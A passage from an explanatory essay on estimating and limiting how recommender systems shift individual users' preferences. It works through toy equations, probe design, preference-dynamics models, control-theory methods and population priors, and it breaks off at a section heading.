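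Even with a correct choice model, more than one belief about a person may give the same prediction. Suppose that β is 1 and the predicted chance that a reader picks crime is 50%. The network could represent her as indifferent (d = 0), or as equally likely to be keen on crime (d = 2) or averse to it (d = −2), since the probabilities for those two tastes, 88% and 12%, average 50%. Several choices in a row would separate these two cases if her taste were stable, but less easily if it were changing. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the correct belief might not be identifiable. In their experiments, restricting beliefs to combinations of a few smooth peaks was enough to recover good ones, but real preferences may not fit that restriction.

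### How closely the old policies resembled the new ones

The simulated records were unusually informative because the recommender's random choices avoided the feedback problem that made Hana, Ruth and Leo look alike. In half of the records, the recommender picked each slate at random from 72 types, most of which concentrated on a narrow range of content. In the other half, it showed the random recommender's even mix 80% of the time and one of the 72 types the rest of the time.

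It also gave the network training examples of the random recommender. In the second half of the data, a record had a 0.8¹⁰ chance, or about 11%, of showing the even mix at all ten steps. If the 7,500 training records were split evenly between the two halves, about 400 were complete examples of the policy that the network later had to predict. Carroll and colleagues deliberately made the data similar to represent a service that had already used something close to its comparison policy.

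The unpenalised, engagement-seeking recommender differed much more from the random recommendations in the records. Random selection from 72 types has less than a one in a billion billion chance of producing any particular sequence of ten. Each type appeared about 600 times in the training data, but the network had to infer the combined effect of a sequence. The recommender also pushed users towards 270°, while under random recommendations they drifted the other way. The records therefore probably contained few users like those it would create, which may be why the network overrated it.

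This is a weakness in a safety check, because old records offer the least guidance about policies that would change people's preferences in new ways, and an operator most needs a warning about those policies. Carroll and colleagues hope that real services have used enough different policies to have sufficiently diverse data. They also expect real users to be more complicated than simulated ones and to require more data.

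### The random recommender as a stand-in for natural drift

Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations as a comparison meant to capture natural drift. Their ideal comparison would be people who could see and consider all available content and had full control over how their preferences developed. Nobody can collect data from such people, but random recommendations at least remove the recommender's ability to steer.

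These slates still influence users, as did the toy feed that picked stories at random. That feed's simulated users expected future feeds to resemble the current one and adapted their tastes to match, so even a balanced mix affected them. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that recommending a title to an average Netflix viewer roughly triples the chance that they will watch it, so they use random recommendations to represent the basic effect of recommending anything.

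Random recommendations have a practical advantage as a baseline because an operator can run them on a small share of traffic and record the results. The operator has no records of what people would do without the service. A penalty based on random recommendations keeps people's preferences close to a path the operator can estimate, though they might have changed differently on their own.

### In what sense the forecast is individual

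The method uses one network for all users rather than estimating a separate rule of change for each person. Only the input history is personal, so Ruth and Martin would get identical forecasts as long as their records were identical. Once Martin had reacted strongly to a few extra crime stories, the network could in principle detect the pattern and predict a larger shift for him, provided its training data included similar people.

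The 2022 experiment could not test this because its simulated users were all equally susceptible. They differed in their initial tastes and in the random element of their choices, but their preferences all changed by the same rule, with the same degree of flexibility. The results show that a network can track different people's preferences when they share a rule, but do not show whether it could tell Martin from Ruth.

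The Netflix model has a similar structure. It summarises each viewer's history into a current preference state, using the same settings for all viewers, because estimating separate preferences for millions of people would take too much computing. Estimating the shared settings takes a lot of data. With data from only 1% of the two million viewers, the model's agreement with experimental results was nearly 60% worse.

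### Tests against real behaviour

The Netflix study also comes closest to testing this approach on real people. Zielnicki and colleagues fitted their model to 35 days of viewing and simulated three other recommenders. They estimated that engagement would be 16% lower with random recommendations, 12% lower if everyone saw the most popular titles, and 4% lower with a simple form of matrix factorisation.

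In a randomised check, Zielnicki and colleagues showed some titles more often and others less, and measured what people watched instead. The predicted and measured substitutions had a correlation of 0.86. This is good evidence that records containing some randomness can predict what real people will do under a modified recommender. But the modifications were only about as large as those in Netflix's routine experiments. An operator concerned about influence also needs to separate the effect of past choices from stable differences between people, and Zielnicki and colleagues say they were more interested in modelling how preferences develop.

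A shopping service had tested two ways of ranking products on its customers, and *UserArena* (2026) repeated the test with eight kinds of simulated user. All eight favoured the same method as the real customers, but they differed on the size of the effect. The best simulator reproduced 71% of the real difference in click rates and five others less than 30%, while two language models, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, gave 158% and 215%. As in the 2022 experiment, the direction of the difference was easier to predict than its size. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) compared simulated users with real ones more broadly, using the results of 55 experiments on food recommendations.

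These studies measured behaviour, and none of them checked a forecast of preference change against people's actual preferences, which nobody can observe directly.

### Why chat logs are harder to reuse

AI assistants also produce large records under successive policies, since each new version of a model behaves differently. Overlap is a greater problem for assistants than for feeds. A feed may have only a few dozen kinds of slate, but two models rarely give the same answer word for word. An analyst would have to group answers into types, such as "recommends the cheaper option", and assume that all the answers in a group affect people alike.

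Replaying old conversations with a new model doesn't solve this. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example in which users ask two models to draft emails. On routine requests, both models produce a usable draft 90% of the time, but the better model's drafts are more often excellent, which encourages its users to make more difficult requests next. The better model succeeds on 70% of these difficult requests, and the other model on 30%. Over two rounds, the better model averages 81% success, compared with 87% for the worse one.

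Replaying the same recorded requests to the old and new models would correctly favour the better one. But it would miss the change in what users ask for, because each recorded request was a response to the old model's last answer. Someone studying influence wants to measure that change. Li's analysis is theoretical and concerns how to compare models, but it shows that replaying a log treats the person as fixed, so replay alone can't estimate how their preferences change.

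In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed 140,000 chatbot sessions from 7,955 people and found that users settle early into ways of interacting, and that early exploration correlates strongly with later habits. Records of established users may therefore vary little, and the period when an assistant had the most effect may be short or missing from them. However, the study examined how people write to chatbots, not what they prefer.

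Researchers have begun to test assistants on changing preferences, but with simulated users. In *ACCORD* (2026), a simulated shopper may start to want running shoes with carbon-fibre plates only after the assistant mentions a pair that has them. Each scenario specifies in advance which information triggers which preference, so the benchmark can test whether an assistant notices a new preference, but not how often real people would form one.

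### The records came from people

Off-policy estimation can avoid the need to experiment on a particular reader, but someone had to receive the varied recommendations in the records. In half of the simulated data, the recommender concentrated on randomly chosen kinds of content. On a real service, each of those slates would have been a small experiment on a person. Netflix's validation experiment lasted five weeks and had eight groups of about a million viewers each.

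Exposures may also change later recommendations more for some people than for others. Luo and colleagues argue that the sleep campaign was likely to change them most for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The recommender's data suggested that these people were interested but left this uncertain, so a new reaction from them added more information. If they are right, the most informative exposures are also the most likely to alter what a person sees afterwards.

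Automated accounts can show what a recommender would offer a person without exposing anyone to it. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) had bots watch the same videos as a real user, so that YouTube would treat them alike, and then let some of them follow its recommendations by fixed rules. On average, those bots then watched less partisan content than the real user had, especially when the user watched a lot of it. This method can't show how the person would have changed, because a bot has no preferences for the videos to influence.

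An operator could also reduce the exposure by randomising less often. In the coin-toss example, the feed might pick a crime story on one day in ten instead of one in two. Each reader would see far fewer randomly chosen stories, but a run of ten crime days would appear in only one record in 10 billion.

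## Can probes be made small enough not to matter?

An operator with no suitable records of a reader could run an experiment on her and try to keep each probe too small to matter. But the toy equation limits how small the total influence can be, because the operator can detect it only if its effect stands out from the random changes in her interests. The operator can still spread that influence over many days and can sometimes make the resulting shifts cancel out.

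### How much influence a measurement takes

Suppose the operator knows a and σ and can observe x exactly, which is more than any real system could do. Each day, the operator subtracts the interest that would have carried over from the day before:

r(t) = x(t+1) − a x(t) = b u(t) + w(t)

The remainder r(t) is the shift from that day's probe plus the day's random change. The best estimate of b is the sum of all the products u(t) r(t), divided by the sum of the squared probes. Its standard error is

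SE = σ / √(Σ u(t)²).

Larger or more numerous probes therefore give a better estimate. But each probe also displaces the reader by b u(t), and dividing b by its standard error gives

b / SE = √(Σ (b u(t))²) / σ.

The right-hand side contains only the displacements and the noise. To detect an influence at two standard errors, a common threshold, the squared displacements must add up to 4σ², so a single probe would have to move the person by 2σ. If σ is 0.2, that is 0.4 stories a day for both Ruth and Martin, though moving Ruth that far takes four extra stories and moving Martin takes only 0.8.

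A threshold of two standard errors is modest. If the true influence is exactly at the threshold, random error will put the estimate below it half the time. To make the standard error a tenth of b, the squared displacements would have to add up to 100σ², which is 25 times what the two-standard-error threshold requires.

### Many small probes

The operator can spread the same total over several days. With n equal probes, each needs to move the reader by only 2σ/√n. The table shows how this affects the reader, ignoring random changes.

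| Probes | Shift from each | Total shift, one direction, a = 1 | Total shift, one direction, a = 0.9 | Largest shift at any time, alternating directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2σ | 2σ | 2σ | 2σ |
| 4 | 1σ | 4σ | 3.4σ | 1σ |
| 25 | 0.4σ | 10σ | 3.7σ | 0.4σ |
| 100 | 0.2σ | 20σ | 2.0σ | 0.2σ |

If shifts are permanent (a = 1) and all go the same way, replacing one large probe with many smaller ones makes things worse. A hundred probes, each a tenth as strong as the large one, move the reader ten times as far in total. Her interests would also wander more on their own over 100 days, with a standard deviation of 10σ, but the probes still move her twice that distance.

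Alternating the direction of the probes avoids the build-up. The feed shows slightly more crime than usual one day and slightly less the next. The standard error depends on the squares of the probes, so alternating their signs loses no information. The total shift depends on their sum, which is zero. After 100 alternating probes with a = 1, the reader is where she would have been without them. With a = 0.9, she is about 0.1σ away.

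Unlike constant exposure, alternation also separates b from the unknown baseline constant c, because c affects high and low days equally and drops out of the comparison.

Smaller probes take longer. To keep each shift below 0.05σ, the operator would need 1,600 daily probes, which would take more than four years, and the reader's b might change in that time. Noisy measurements would increase the number of probes further. Suppose clicks gave a reading of x with an error of standard deviation 1, with a at 0.9 and σ at 0.2. An operator who compared each day's reading with the previous one, and chose each probe's direction at random, would need about 46 times as many probes.

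Whether many small probes are better than a few large ones also depends on what counts as harm. Kanwal and Tran's two caps, on momentary and on total distance from the baseline, can favour different designs. A hundred alternating probes keep the distance at any moment to 0.2σ, but with a = 1 the daily distances add up to 10σ. Two opposite probes of 1.4σ give the same information with a total distance of 1.4σ.

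### When opposite probes do not cancel

Alternating probes cancel out only if they produce equal and opposite responses. Suppose that an extra crime story raises a reader's interest by 0.2σ, but removing one lowers it by only 0.1σ. With a = 1, a hundred alternating probes would leave her 5σ above her starting point. These responses are identical to an influence of 0.15σ in each direction plus a steady rise of 0.05σ a day, so an operator who fitted a model with one b and a constant c would attribute the whole 5σ to natural drift.

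In some models, opposite items push people the same way. *Influencing Bandits* (Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir, 2024) models a population with two types of people, in which each recommendation shifts the balance between the types. If someone likes the recommended item, the type that prefers it grows, and if not, the other type grows. As a toy example, say that crime fans like 90% of recommended crime stories and 20% of recommended sports stories. Showing a crime fan a crime story then increases the share of crime fans 90% of the time, and showing them a sports story increases it 80% of the time, because they usually dislike sports stories. Alternating the two for crime fans would therefore make crime more popular instead of keeping its popularity level.

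Nadkarni and colleagues want to shape preferences, and they show that the best way to promote an item is sometimes to recommend its rival. The same mechanism would prevent an operator from staying neutral by giving both sides equal space.

Habits and memories cause a different problem, because an opposite probe may not undo them. If a reader subscribes to a crime podcast during a week of extra crime stories, a week with fewer won't cancel the subscription or make her forget what she has read. Someone who hears a good argument for a policy and then a good argument against it may support it as much as before, yet respond differently to the next argument because she now knows both. Here x has returned to its old value, but b has changed. Follow-ups of AI conversations suggest that shifts can also fade at different speeds, so two that cancel today may not cancel next month.

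### Starting small and stopping early

A probe must move everybody by the same amount for its effect to be detected, but a probe of fixed size moves some people further than others. The four stories needed to measure Ruth's influence coefficient, b, would move Martin by two stories a day, five times as far as necessary. The most susceptible people therefore need the smallest probes, but the operator can't choose the right size in advance without knowing b.

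One solution is to begin with a very small probe, increase it gradually, and stop as soon as the influence is clear. In this toy example, σ is 0.2, a brief headline counts as half a story, and the operator stops when the estimate exceeds two standard errors. The table assumes each estimate equals the true value.

| Probe | Extra stories | Standard error so far | Ruth's shift | Ruth's b / SE | Martin's shift | Martin's b / SE |
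|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 2.80 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 1.15 | stopped | stopped |
| 4 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 2.30 | stopped | stopped |

Martin's largest shift is 0.5 instead of 2. In practice, random variation would make some experiments stop too early and others too late. Checking the result after every probe also makes false alarms more likely. For a reader whose influence coefficient is zero, the chance of crossing the threshold at some point rises from about 5% to about 15%. A false alarm does fairly little harm here, since it only makes the operator too careful with someone.

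The experiment can often stop early for Ruth as well. An operator who only wants to know whether she resembles Martin doesn't need to show that her b is above zero, which would take sixteen one-story probes. Four probes give a standard error of 0.1, which puts the midpoint between the two readers' b values, 0.3, two standard errors from each.

Research on experiment design supports the sequential approach. *Adaptive experiment design for LTI systems* (2013) explains that the best experiment usually depends on the quantities it is meant to measure, so an obvious method is to redesign it at each step using the latest estimate. *Experiment design using prior knowledge on controllability and stabilizability* (2025) predicts that choosing each input based on the data so far will make an experiment shorter than following a fixed plan. But trusting the latest estimate is risky when the person is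 susceptible. After the first probe in the table, there is about a one-in-six chance that Martin's estimate is 0.1 or lower, and an operator who trusted that estimate would next give him a probe meant for Ruth.

### When every rating is also a push

So far, the operator has been able to observe x without doing anything. In Dean and Morgenstern's *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, which treats stationary preferences as a goal, a system can learn about a person only by showing her items, and each item also changes her preferences.

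The preference state p is a list of numbers, such as one for each attribute of a film, and each item q is a list of the same kind. Both have length 1, so only their directions matter. The alignment p·q, found by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results, runs from −1 to 1 and gives the person's rating of the item. After she has seen the item, her preference becomes

p(t) + η (p(t)·q(t)) q(t),

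rescaled to length 1. The step size η (eta) plays roughly the part of b. If she likes the item, she moves towards it, and if she dislikes it, she moves away. In both cases, the strength of the push depends on how strongly she feels.

If an item is q = (1, 0) and a person is p = (0.5, 0.866), their alignment is 0.5. With η = 0.1, each viewing multiplies her first number by 1.1 and leaves the second unchanged, and then rescaling shrinks both. Without the rescaling, ten viewings would bring the numbers to 1.297 and 0.866, so her alignment with the item becomes 1.297/√(1.297² + 0.866²), or about 0.83. More generally, if m is the alignment, each viewing divides 1/m² − 1 by (1 + η)². In this example, ten viewings reduce that quantity from 3 to about 0.45.

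A system that assumed fixed preferences might repeat an item to average out errors in the ratings. In this example, the ten ratings, each made just before a push, average 0.66, although her original rating was 0.5. Dean and Morgenstern prove that a system can repeat almost any item she mildly likes and soon get nearly perfect ratings because her preferences come to match it, so high ratings don't show that a system has understood someone.

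In this model, showing a person the opposite of an item adds to the first item's effect instead of cancelling it. Replacing q with −q changes the sign twice in the update, so the update stays the same. If the person above sees the item and then its exact opposite, her alignment with the first rises from 0.50 to 0.54 and then to 0.57, because she moves towards the item she likes and then away from the one she dislikes.

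### Holding a preference nearly still

Repeatedly recommending even the item closest to a person's taste gradually changes her taste to match that item. To keep her taste still, Dean and Morgenstern pick items at random from a set that surrounds it, with probabilities chosen so that the average push is in the direction of the taste she already has.

For example, let p be (1, 0) and let one item lie 30 degrees to each side of it. With η = 0.1, the first item turns her preference by 2.3 degrees, and the second turns it back to within about 0.1 degrees of where it began. The two turns nearly cancel because the items lie on opposite sides of her preference, even though she likes both.

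In general, the average push is a matrix, the average of q qᵀ over the items, and her preference converges to its dominant eigenvector, the direction the matrix stretches most. The designer chooses the probabilities so that this direction equals her initial preference. This is possible only if some mix of items in the catalogue, each with a positive weight, adds up to her preference after the signs of the items she dislikes are reversed.

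The proof also assumes that she becomes less sensitive over time, with a step size of η/(t + s) after t recommendations. Her distance from her initial preference, summed over time, then grows only with the logarithm of the number of recommendations. With a constant step size, her preference never settles, because each new item moves it. Even in the favourable case the guarantee is loose, because it limits a measure of misalignment that can never exceed 1, and the limit stays above 1 until the number of recommendations is more than 28 times s.

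The method has to balance items around the person, not the catalogue. Lankireddy and colleagues model a recommender without this precaution, which tries to learn a person's tastes while she moves part of the way towards every item she sees, by smaller and smaller amounts. If the recommender explores heavily, often picking items almost at random, her long-run preference is the same whatever she preferred at the start. If every pick is random, she ends up at the average of all the items.

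One example has three items, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). A user whose preferences start at (0.2, 0.7) clearly favours the second attribute, but random recommendations would eventually move her to (0.57, 0.57), where she favours neither. Each recommendation is a small probe, but together they erase the preference the system was supposed to learn.

Reducing exploration doesn't solve the problem. Lankireddy and colleagues simulated three users with different initial tastes and varied how strongly the recommender favours items it expects a user to like. With this setting at 7, all three users ended up with the same preference. At 8, their final preferences depended on their initial tastes. But when the setting is very high, a user's initial tastes mainly determine which item the recommender pushes, and the user's preference then moves toward that item. These results apply to recommendations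 that never stop. A short burst of random items would change preferences less, particularly if its effects faded as they do in the toy equation with a = 0.9.

### Recovering the original preference

Dean and Morgenstern's method for keeping a person's preference from changing requires her initial preference, which the system can't observe directly. They prove that the system can infer it from her ratings, even though her preference changed while she made them, if the items span every dimension of her preference, the ratings contain no errors, and the system knows the step size. It needs the step size to calculate how far each item moved her preference.

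Suppose the person who began at (0.5, 0.866), or 60 degrees from the first item, rates that item 0.5. On its own, this rating fits a preference 60 degrees to either side of the item. The item then shifts her preference to 57.6 degrees, and she gives a second item, at 45 degrees, a rating of 0.976. No fixed preference fits both ratings exactly, but a system given η = 0.1 could correct for the shift and recover the original 60 degrees.

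Correcting the estimate doesn't return the person to 60 degrees. The system now has a precise estimate of what she used to prefer, but the second item has pulled her to 56.5, so the system's questions have moved her 3.5 degrees away from that preference.

Under the update rule, a second item at right angles to the first would have returned her exactly to her starting point, because each item would have multiplied one of her two numbers by 1.1 and the rescaling would have undone both changes. The same is true for any complete set of mutually perpendicular items, each shown once with a constant step size, so this balanced design needs no prior knowledge of the person. Real items are unlikely to be perpendicular, since most crime films also have some romance or comedy in them, and people's responses may not follow the rule.

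The proof is also limited to *local* invertibility, meaning that slightly different initial preferences produce different ratings. It doesn't rule out a very different preference producing the same ratings. Dean and Morgenstern leave noisy ratings to future work, along with learning an unknown rule for how preferences change.

In principle, two ratings of one item would be enough to determine η in their model. The person in the first example would rate the item at 0.500 and then at 0.536, and the recursion gives a step size of 0.1. But on a five-star scale, the two ratings would differ by about 0.07 stars. With ordinary errors in the ratings, the system would need a larger shift or many more ratings to estimate η, as in the toy equation.

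### Learning the rule of change from ratings

A follow-up removes two of these restrictions. Sattar, Jedra and Dean (2024), in *Learning Linear Dynamics from Bilinear Observations*, learn the rule itself from noisy measurements of a single person or machine. They describe the observer effect as a general problem, which also occurs when a measuring device alters the resistance of an electronic circuit. Their model is

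x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t),
y(t) = u(t)ᵀ C x(t) + z(t).

The first line is the toy equation with several preferences and several attributes, so A and B are tables of numbers instead of single values. The second line is the rating, which depends on the product of the recommended item u and the hidden preference x, with z as the error. If u is zero, the rating is only error, so the system can't learn anything about x without showing an item that may also change x.

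With random inputs, the error in the estimates shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of ratings, but a single person would have to supply a great many ratings. The method estimates p²L numbers, where p is the number of item attributes and L is the number of past recommendations it takes into account. With 10 attributes and 20 past recommendations, it has to estimate 2,000 numbers, so it needs more than 2,000 ratings to give a unique answer.

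The result also requires a stable system, in which the effects of each item eventually fade, so the guarantee doesn't cover permanent influence, the most worrying kind. The learned model can predict future ratings, but it determines the hidden preferences only up to a change of coordinates, so the numbers in x need not correspond to recognisable interests. The paper sets no limit on how far the random inputs shift the person's preferences.

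Small probes are much less efficient under the rating equation. An item with weak attributes moves someone less, and her rating of it also reveals less. Influence appears in the ratings as the effect of one item multiplied by the strength of the next, so halving the strength of both cuts the signal to a quarter. If rating errors are the main source of noise, the system then needs sixteen times as many ratings to reach the same precision. In the toy equation, where the operator sees x directly, halving the probe strength requires only four times as many probes.

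Choosing what to show someone and estimating what they prefer therefore become a single problem. In a linear system, engineers can usually separate the two tasks by estimating the state first and then acting as if the estimate were correct. Sattar, Jedra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* that this separation fails when the action also determines how well the state can be observed. They use changing preferences as one example, and list learning and controlling such systems at the same time as an open problem.

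### How engineers limit the disturbance

Factories face a milder form of the dilemma. To tune the controller of a chemical plant, engineers add a test signal to the plant's inputs, which makes the product slightly worse during the test. Traditionally, they fixed the strength of the signal and looked for the most informative signal of that strength. *Least costly identification experiment for control* (Bombois, Scorletti and colleagues, 2006) reverses this by fixing the accuracy that the controller needs and minimizing the duration of the experiment, the loss of performance due to the signal, or a combination of the two.

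An operator who wants to leave people alone should prefer this version. If a standard error of 0.1 is enough to choose a safe policy, the squared probes in the toy example need to add up to 4, and any further probing is unjustified. The traditional version would use all the disturbance the operator had allowed. Forgione (2013) notes that the least costly approach is limited because it separates the experiment from normal operation. A news feed has no separate experimental phase, since everything it shows can influence the reader.

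*Dual control*, an idea that goes back to the engineer Alexander Feldbaum around 1960, chooses each action both for its effect on a system and for what it reveals about that system. *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach for Dual Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2019) describes dynamic programming, which plans backwards through every possible future, as the exact solution. Because this is computationally difficult, many methods use passive learning instead, in which the controller acts only to meet its goal and learns from whatever it happens to observe. *Sequential learning and control* (2023) discusses an intermediate approach that first probes to reduce only the uncertainty that matters for the goal, then designs a cautious controller.

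*A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025) lets a robot explore only if it can prove that the manoeuvre is safe, useful and within a budget. To apply the same rule to a reader, the operator would need an upper limit on her influence coefficient, b. Suppose b can't exceed 0.5 and no probe may shift anyone by more than 0.1. The first probes can then be no larger than 0.2 stories. At that size, detecting the influence on Martin at two standard errors would take 16 days, and detecting the influence on Ruth would take 400. The operator could use larger probes as evidence came in. After 100 days, an estimate of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.1 would suggest a limit of about 0.3 for b, which would allow probes of 0.33 stories. But the proof of safety depends on the first limit being right, and the operator can't look up how susceptible a newspaper reader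 could be.

Some results in control theory favour doing all the probing at the start instead of starting small. *Optimal exploration strategies for finite horizon regret minimization in some adaptive control* (Colin, Hjalmarsson and Bombois, 2022) adds up the losses from probing and from acting on poor estimates over a fixed period. In its approximate model, the best plan is to add no test signal at all or to put all of it into the first step. Information is most useful when it arrives early, and spreading the signal over several steps does not reduce the loss for a given amount of information, because both are proportional to the square of the signal's size. If normal operation reveals nothing about one of the unknowns, as with the feed that made Hana, Ruth and Leo look alike, the best plan always includes a probe.

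Simulations of a different problem also favour an early burst of exploration. In *Regret Minimization in Scalar, Static, Non-linear Optimization Problems* (2024), exploring immediately reduced the total loss over 50 steps by about 12% compared with not exploring. It increased the loss at first, but the cumulative loss had fallen back to the level without exploration after about half of the steps.

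These plans suit a machine better than a person. Calculating the ideal first pulse requires the values that the pulse is meant to measure, and an operator who used the average reader's values instead would make it far too large for Martin. Adding up squared shifts also counts one shift of 2σ the same as a hundred shifts of 0.2σ. This may be reasonable for the quality of a chemical, but one large shift could lead a reader to subscribe to something or join a group when a hundred small ones might not.

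Engineers have not fully solved even their own version of the problem. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) lists balancing information gain against performance loss during data collection as a critical research direction. *Experiment Design for Set-membership Identification* (2026) leaves experiments with limits on the system's path to future work. Engineers also have the advantage of knowing the temperature or speed at which their machine should run, whereas an operator has to estimate how a reader's preferences would have changed without the operator's system.

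### Experiments on how individuals respond to goals

Health researchers have already used these engineering methods to model individual people. In a 2025 trial protocol, *Optimizing and Testing an Individualized and Adaptive Physical Activity Digital Health Intervention*, participants first wear a fitness watch for 10 days without receiving any goals. An app then gives each person a different step goal every day, with points as a reward, and fits a separate model to each person's response. The goals follow a pseudorandom sequence, which looks random but comes from a fixed rule, and they don't depend on whether the person met earlier goals. This avoids the feedback that makes ordinary records hard to interpret.

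An earlier 12-week experiment with an app called Just Walk used a similar design. *Tutorial for Using Control Systems Engineering to Optimize Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions* (2018) reports that analysing existing data had not been enough to estimate the researchers' model rigorously, and that the experiment produced valuable data for it. The experiment also made people walk more, which was welcome because the participants were inactive adults using an app designed to get them moving. A reader who opens a news feed hasn't asked for her interests to change, so an operator would have to count a similar side effect as a drawback.

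## How much can other people's data say about this person?

Every probe of a reader disturbs her a little, but a news feed's operator can study data about other people without affecting her. When a new reader joins, the operator may already have years of records on thousands of others, along with the results of randomised trials. The operator can use these to estimate how the average reader responds and how widely readers differ, but it is harder to work out what those estimates imply for any one reader.

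### What a trial's average leaves out

A randomised trial assigns the treatment at random, so the two groups should differ only in the treatment and in random variation. The difference between their averages therefore estimates the treatment's average effect on the participants. It does not show how the treatment affected any one person, because nobody was in both groups at once.

As with the trials of questions, very different sets of people can produce the same average. If the influence coefficient b averages 0.108, every reader could have that b, or 98% of readers could average 0.1 and the other 2% average 0.5. The spread of the results can help distinguish these cases, because a treatment that affects people differently usually makes their results more varied. If b has a standard deviation of 0.05 in the larger group and 0.1 in the smaller one, and σ is 0.2, the next day's interest would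 have a standard deviation of about 0.214 among treated readers and 0.2 among untreated readers. The operator would need roughly 900 treated and 900 untreated readers to detect that difference at two standard errors, and would still not know which readers were susceptible.

Averages can even show a pattern that fits no participant. Suppose a statistic, a personal story and a question shift one reader's opinion by 6, 1 and 2 points, and another's by 2, 6 and 3. On average the statistic works best (4 points), followed by the story (3.5) and the question (2.5), but neither reader responds in that order. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) demonstrate the same problem with simulated data. They also document claims in experimental psychology that describe only a minority of the participants, sometimes a tiny one.

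### Patterns across people and within one person

Comparing people without an experiment can also mislead, because a correlation across people need not hold within one person. For example, people who type faster make fewer mistakes because they are more practised, but any one of them makes more mistakes when she speeds up. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) uses this case to explain the problem.

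The psychologist Peter Molenaar had made the general argument in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004). Results about differences between people carry over to changes within a person only if the process is *ergodic*, which requires that everyone follow the same process and that its mean and variance stay constant over time. Borsboom and Haslbeck write in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* that Molenaar showed results rarely transfer without unrealistic assumptions. Preferences under a feed meet neither condition, because Ruth and Martin follow different processes and a feed that changes what they want also changes the mean.

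Fisher and colleagues measured how far results across people diverge from results within individuals. In one of their six datasets, 78 people, some of them with anxiety or depression, rated their feelings on their phones four times a day for a month. Across people at a given moment, fear and avoidance of activities had an average correlation of 0.46. Within individuals over time, the average was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.23. If those individual correlations follow a bell curve, about one person in six has a negative correlation, meaning they avoid activities less when they are more afraid. Sampling error accounts for some of that spread, but probably not much, since each person supplied about 130 ratings.

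The paper emphasises that correlations varied two to four times as much between individuals as between groups. That ratio depends on group size, because the differences between groups are mostly sampling error and would shrink if the groups were larger. The spread among individuals matters more to an operator, and studying more people would not reduce it. The averages were close in four of the nine comparisons.

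Using a feed's records can lead to the typist mistake of assuming that a pattern across people also holds within each person. Readers who see the most crime stories tend to like such stories the most, because the feed selects stories by taste. Any one of these readers might still tire of crime stories with each extra one.

### Combining one person's data with everyone else's

An operator can use other people's data without assuming that everyone is average. A *population prior* is a starting belief about a person, based on how preferences are distributed among other people. *Partial pooling* combines this belief with the person's own data, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. The neural network that Carroll and colleagues trained on simulated users' records does something similar without an explicit formula.

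In this toy example, influence coefficients follow a bell curve with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. The operator has probed Martin, and his own data give an estimate of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.15, which is roughly what two one-story probes would provide. The weight on his own data is

0.05² / (0.05² + 0.15²) = 0.1,

so the pooled estimate is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. Martin's true value is 0.5, but the operator now believes that it almost certainly lies between 0.05 and 0.23.

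The prior gave almost no probability to the true value, 0.5, which is eight standard deviations above the prior's mean. More data would correct the error slowly. The operator would have to give Martin about sixteen one-story probes before the pooled estimate reached even 0.3.

For most readers, though, pooling helps a lot, and if the bell curve is right, it cuts the average squared error to a tenth of what each person's data alone would give. Efron and Morris (1975) discuss a related method, Stein's estimator, which doesn't need the prior to be right. It pulls separate estimates towards initial guesses, and with three or more people, it always lowers the total expected squared error, however bad the guesses are. If there are 100 people and each estimate has an error variance of 1, the total falls from 100 to 2 when the guesses are exactly right. But one person's expected error can still grow,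 as long as other people's errors shrink by more.

### A small group of susceptible people

Now suppose that 2% of readers form a separate group, whose coefficients have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. The other 98% are as before. To find the chance that Martin belongs to the small group, the operator compares how often each group would produce an estimate of 0.5.

Estimates for the large group have a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.15²), or 0.158, so 0.5 is 2.5 standard deviations above their mean. Estimates for the small group centre on 0.5. An estimate of 0.5 is therefore about 21.5 times as likely for a member of the small group. Multiplying by the starting odds of 2 to 98 gives odds of 0.44 to 1, or about a 31% chance that the person belongs to the small group. The table gives the results for other estimates with the same standard error.

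| Estimate from own data | Pooled estimate, one group | Chance of being in the 2% group | Pooled estimate, two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 2% | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 31% | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 93% | 0.53 |

Even an estimate of 0.7 barely changes the operator's mind if the prior assumes one group, but it makes it almost certain that the reader is susceptible if the prior assumes two. The two priors match for nearly everyone and differ only in the tail, meaning the probability they give to values far from the average. Whether pooling protects someone like Martin therefore depends on the shape of that tail.

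The pooled estimate of 0.25 in the middle row averages two possibilities, a coefficient near 0.14 and one near 0.5, and few readers have a coefficient in between. An operator should keep the 31% chance that this reader's coefficient is near 0.5. Whether that chance is high enough to justify caution depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If just two more probes gave the same result, the chance would rise to 85%, while the one-group estimate would only reach 0.17.

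Martin's chance of being in the small group depends on the 2% figure, for which the operator needs a source. With the same data, his chance would be 10% if the true share were 0.5%, and 53% if it were 5%. Fitting a single bell curve to a population that contains both groups doesn't solve the problem. The curve would have a mean of 0.108 and a standard deviation of 0.076, and Martin's pooled estimate would be 0.19, still more than four standard deviations below his true value.

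An operator who checked only average accuracy would not notice the mistake either. Suppose the operator uses the original one-group prior in the two-group population. The average squared error is still 78% lower than without pooling, even though it is about six times higher for susceptible people.

### Limiting how far an estimate moves

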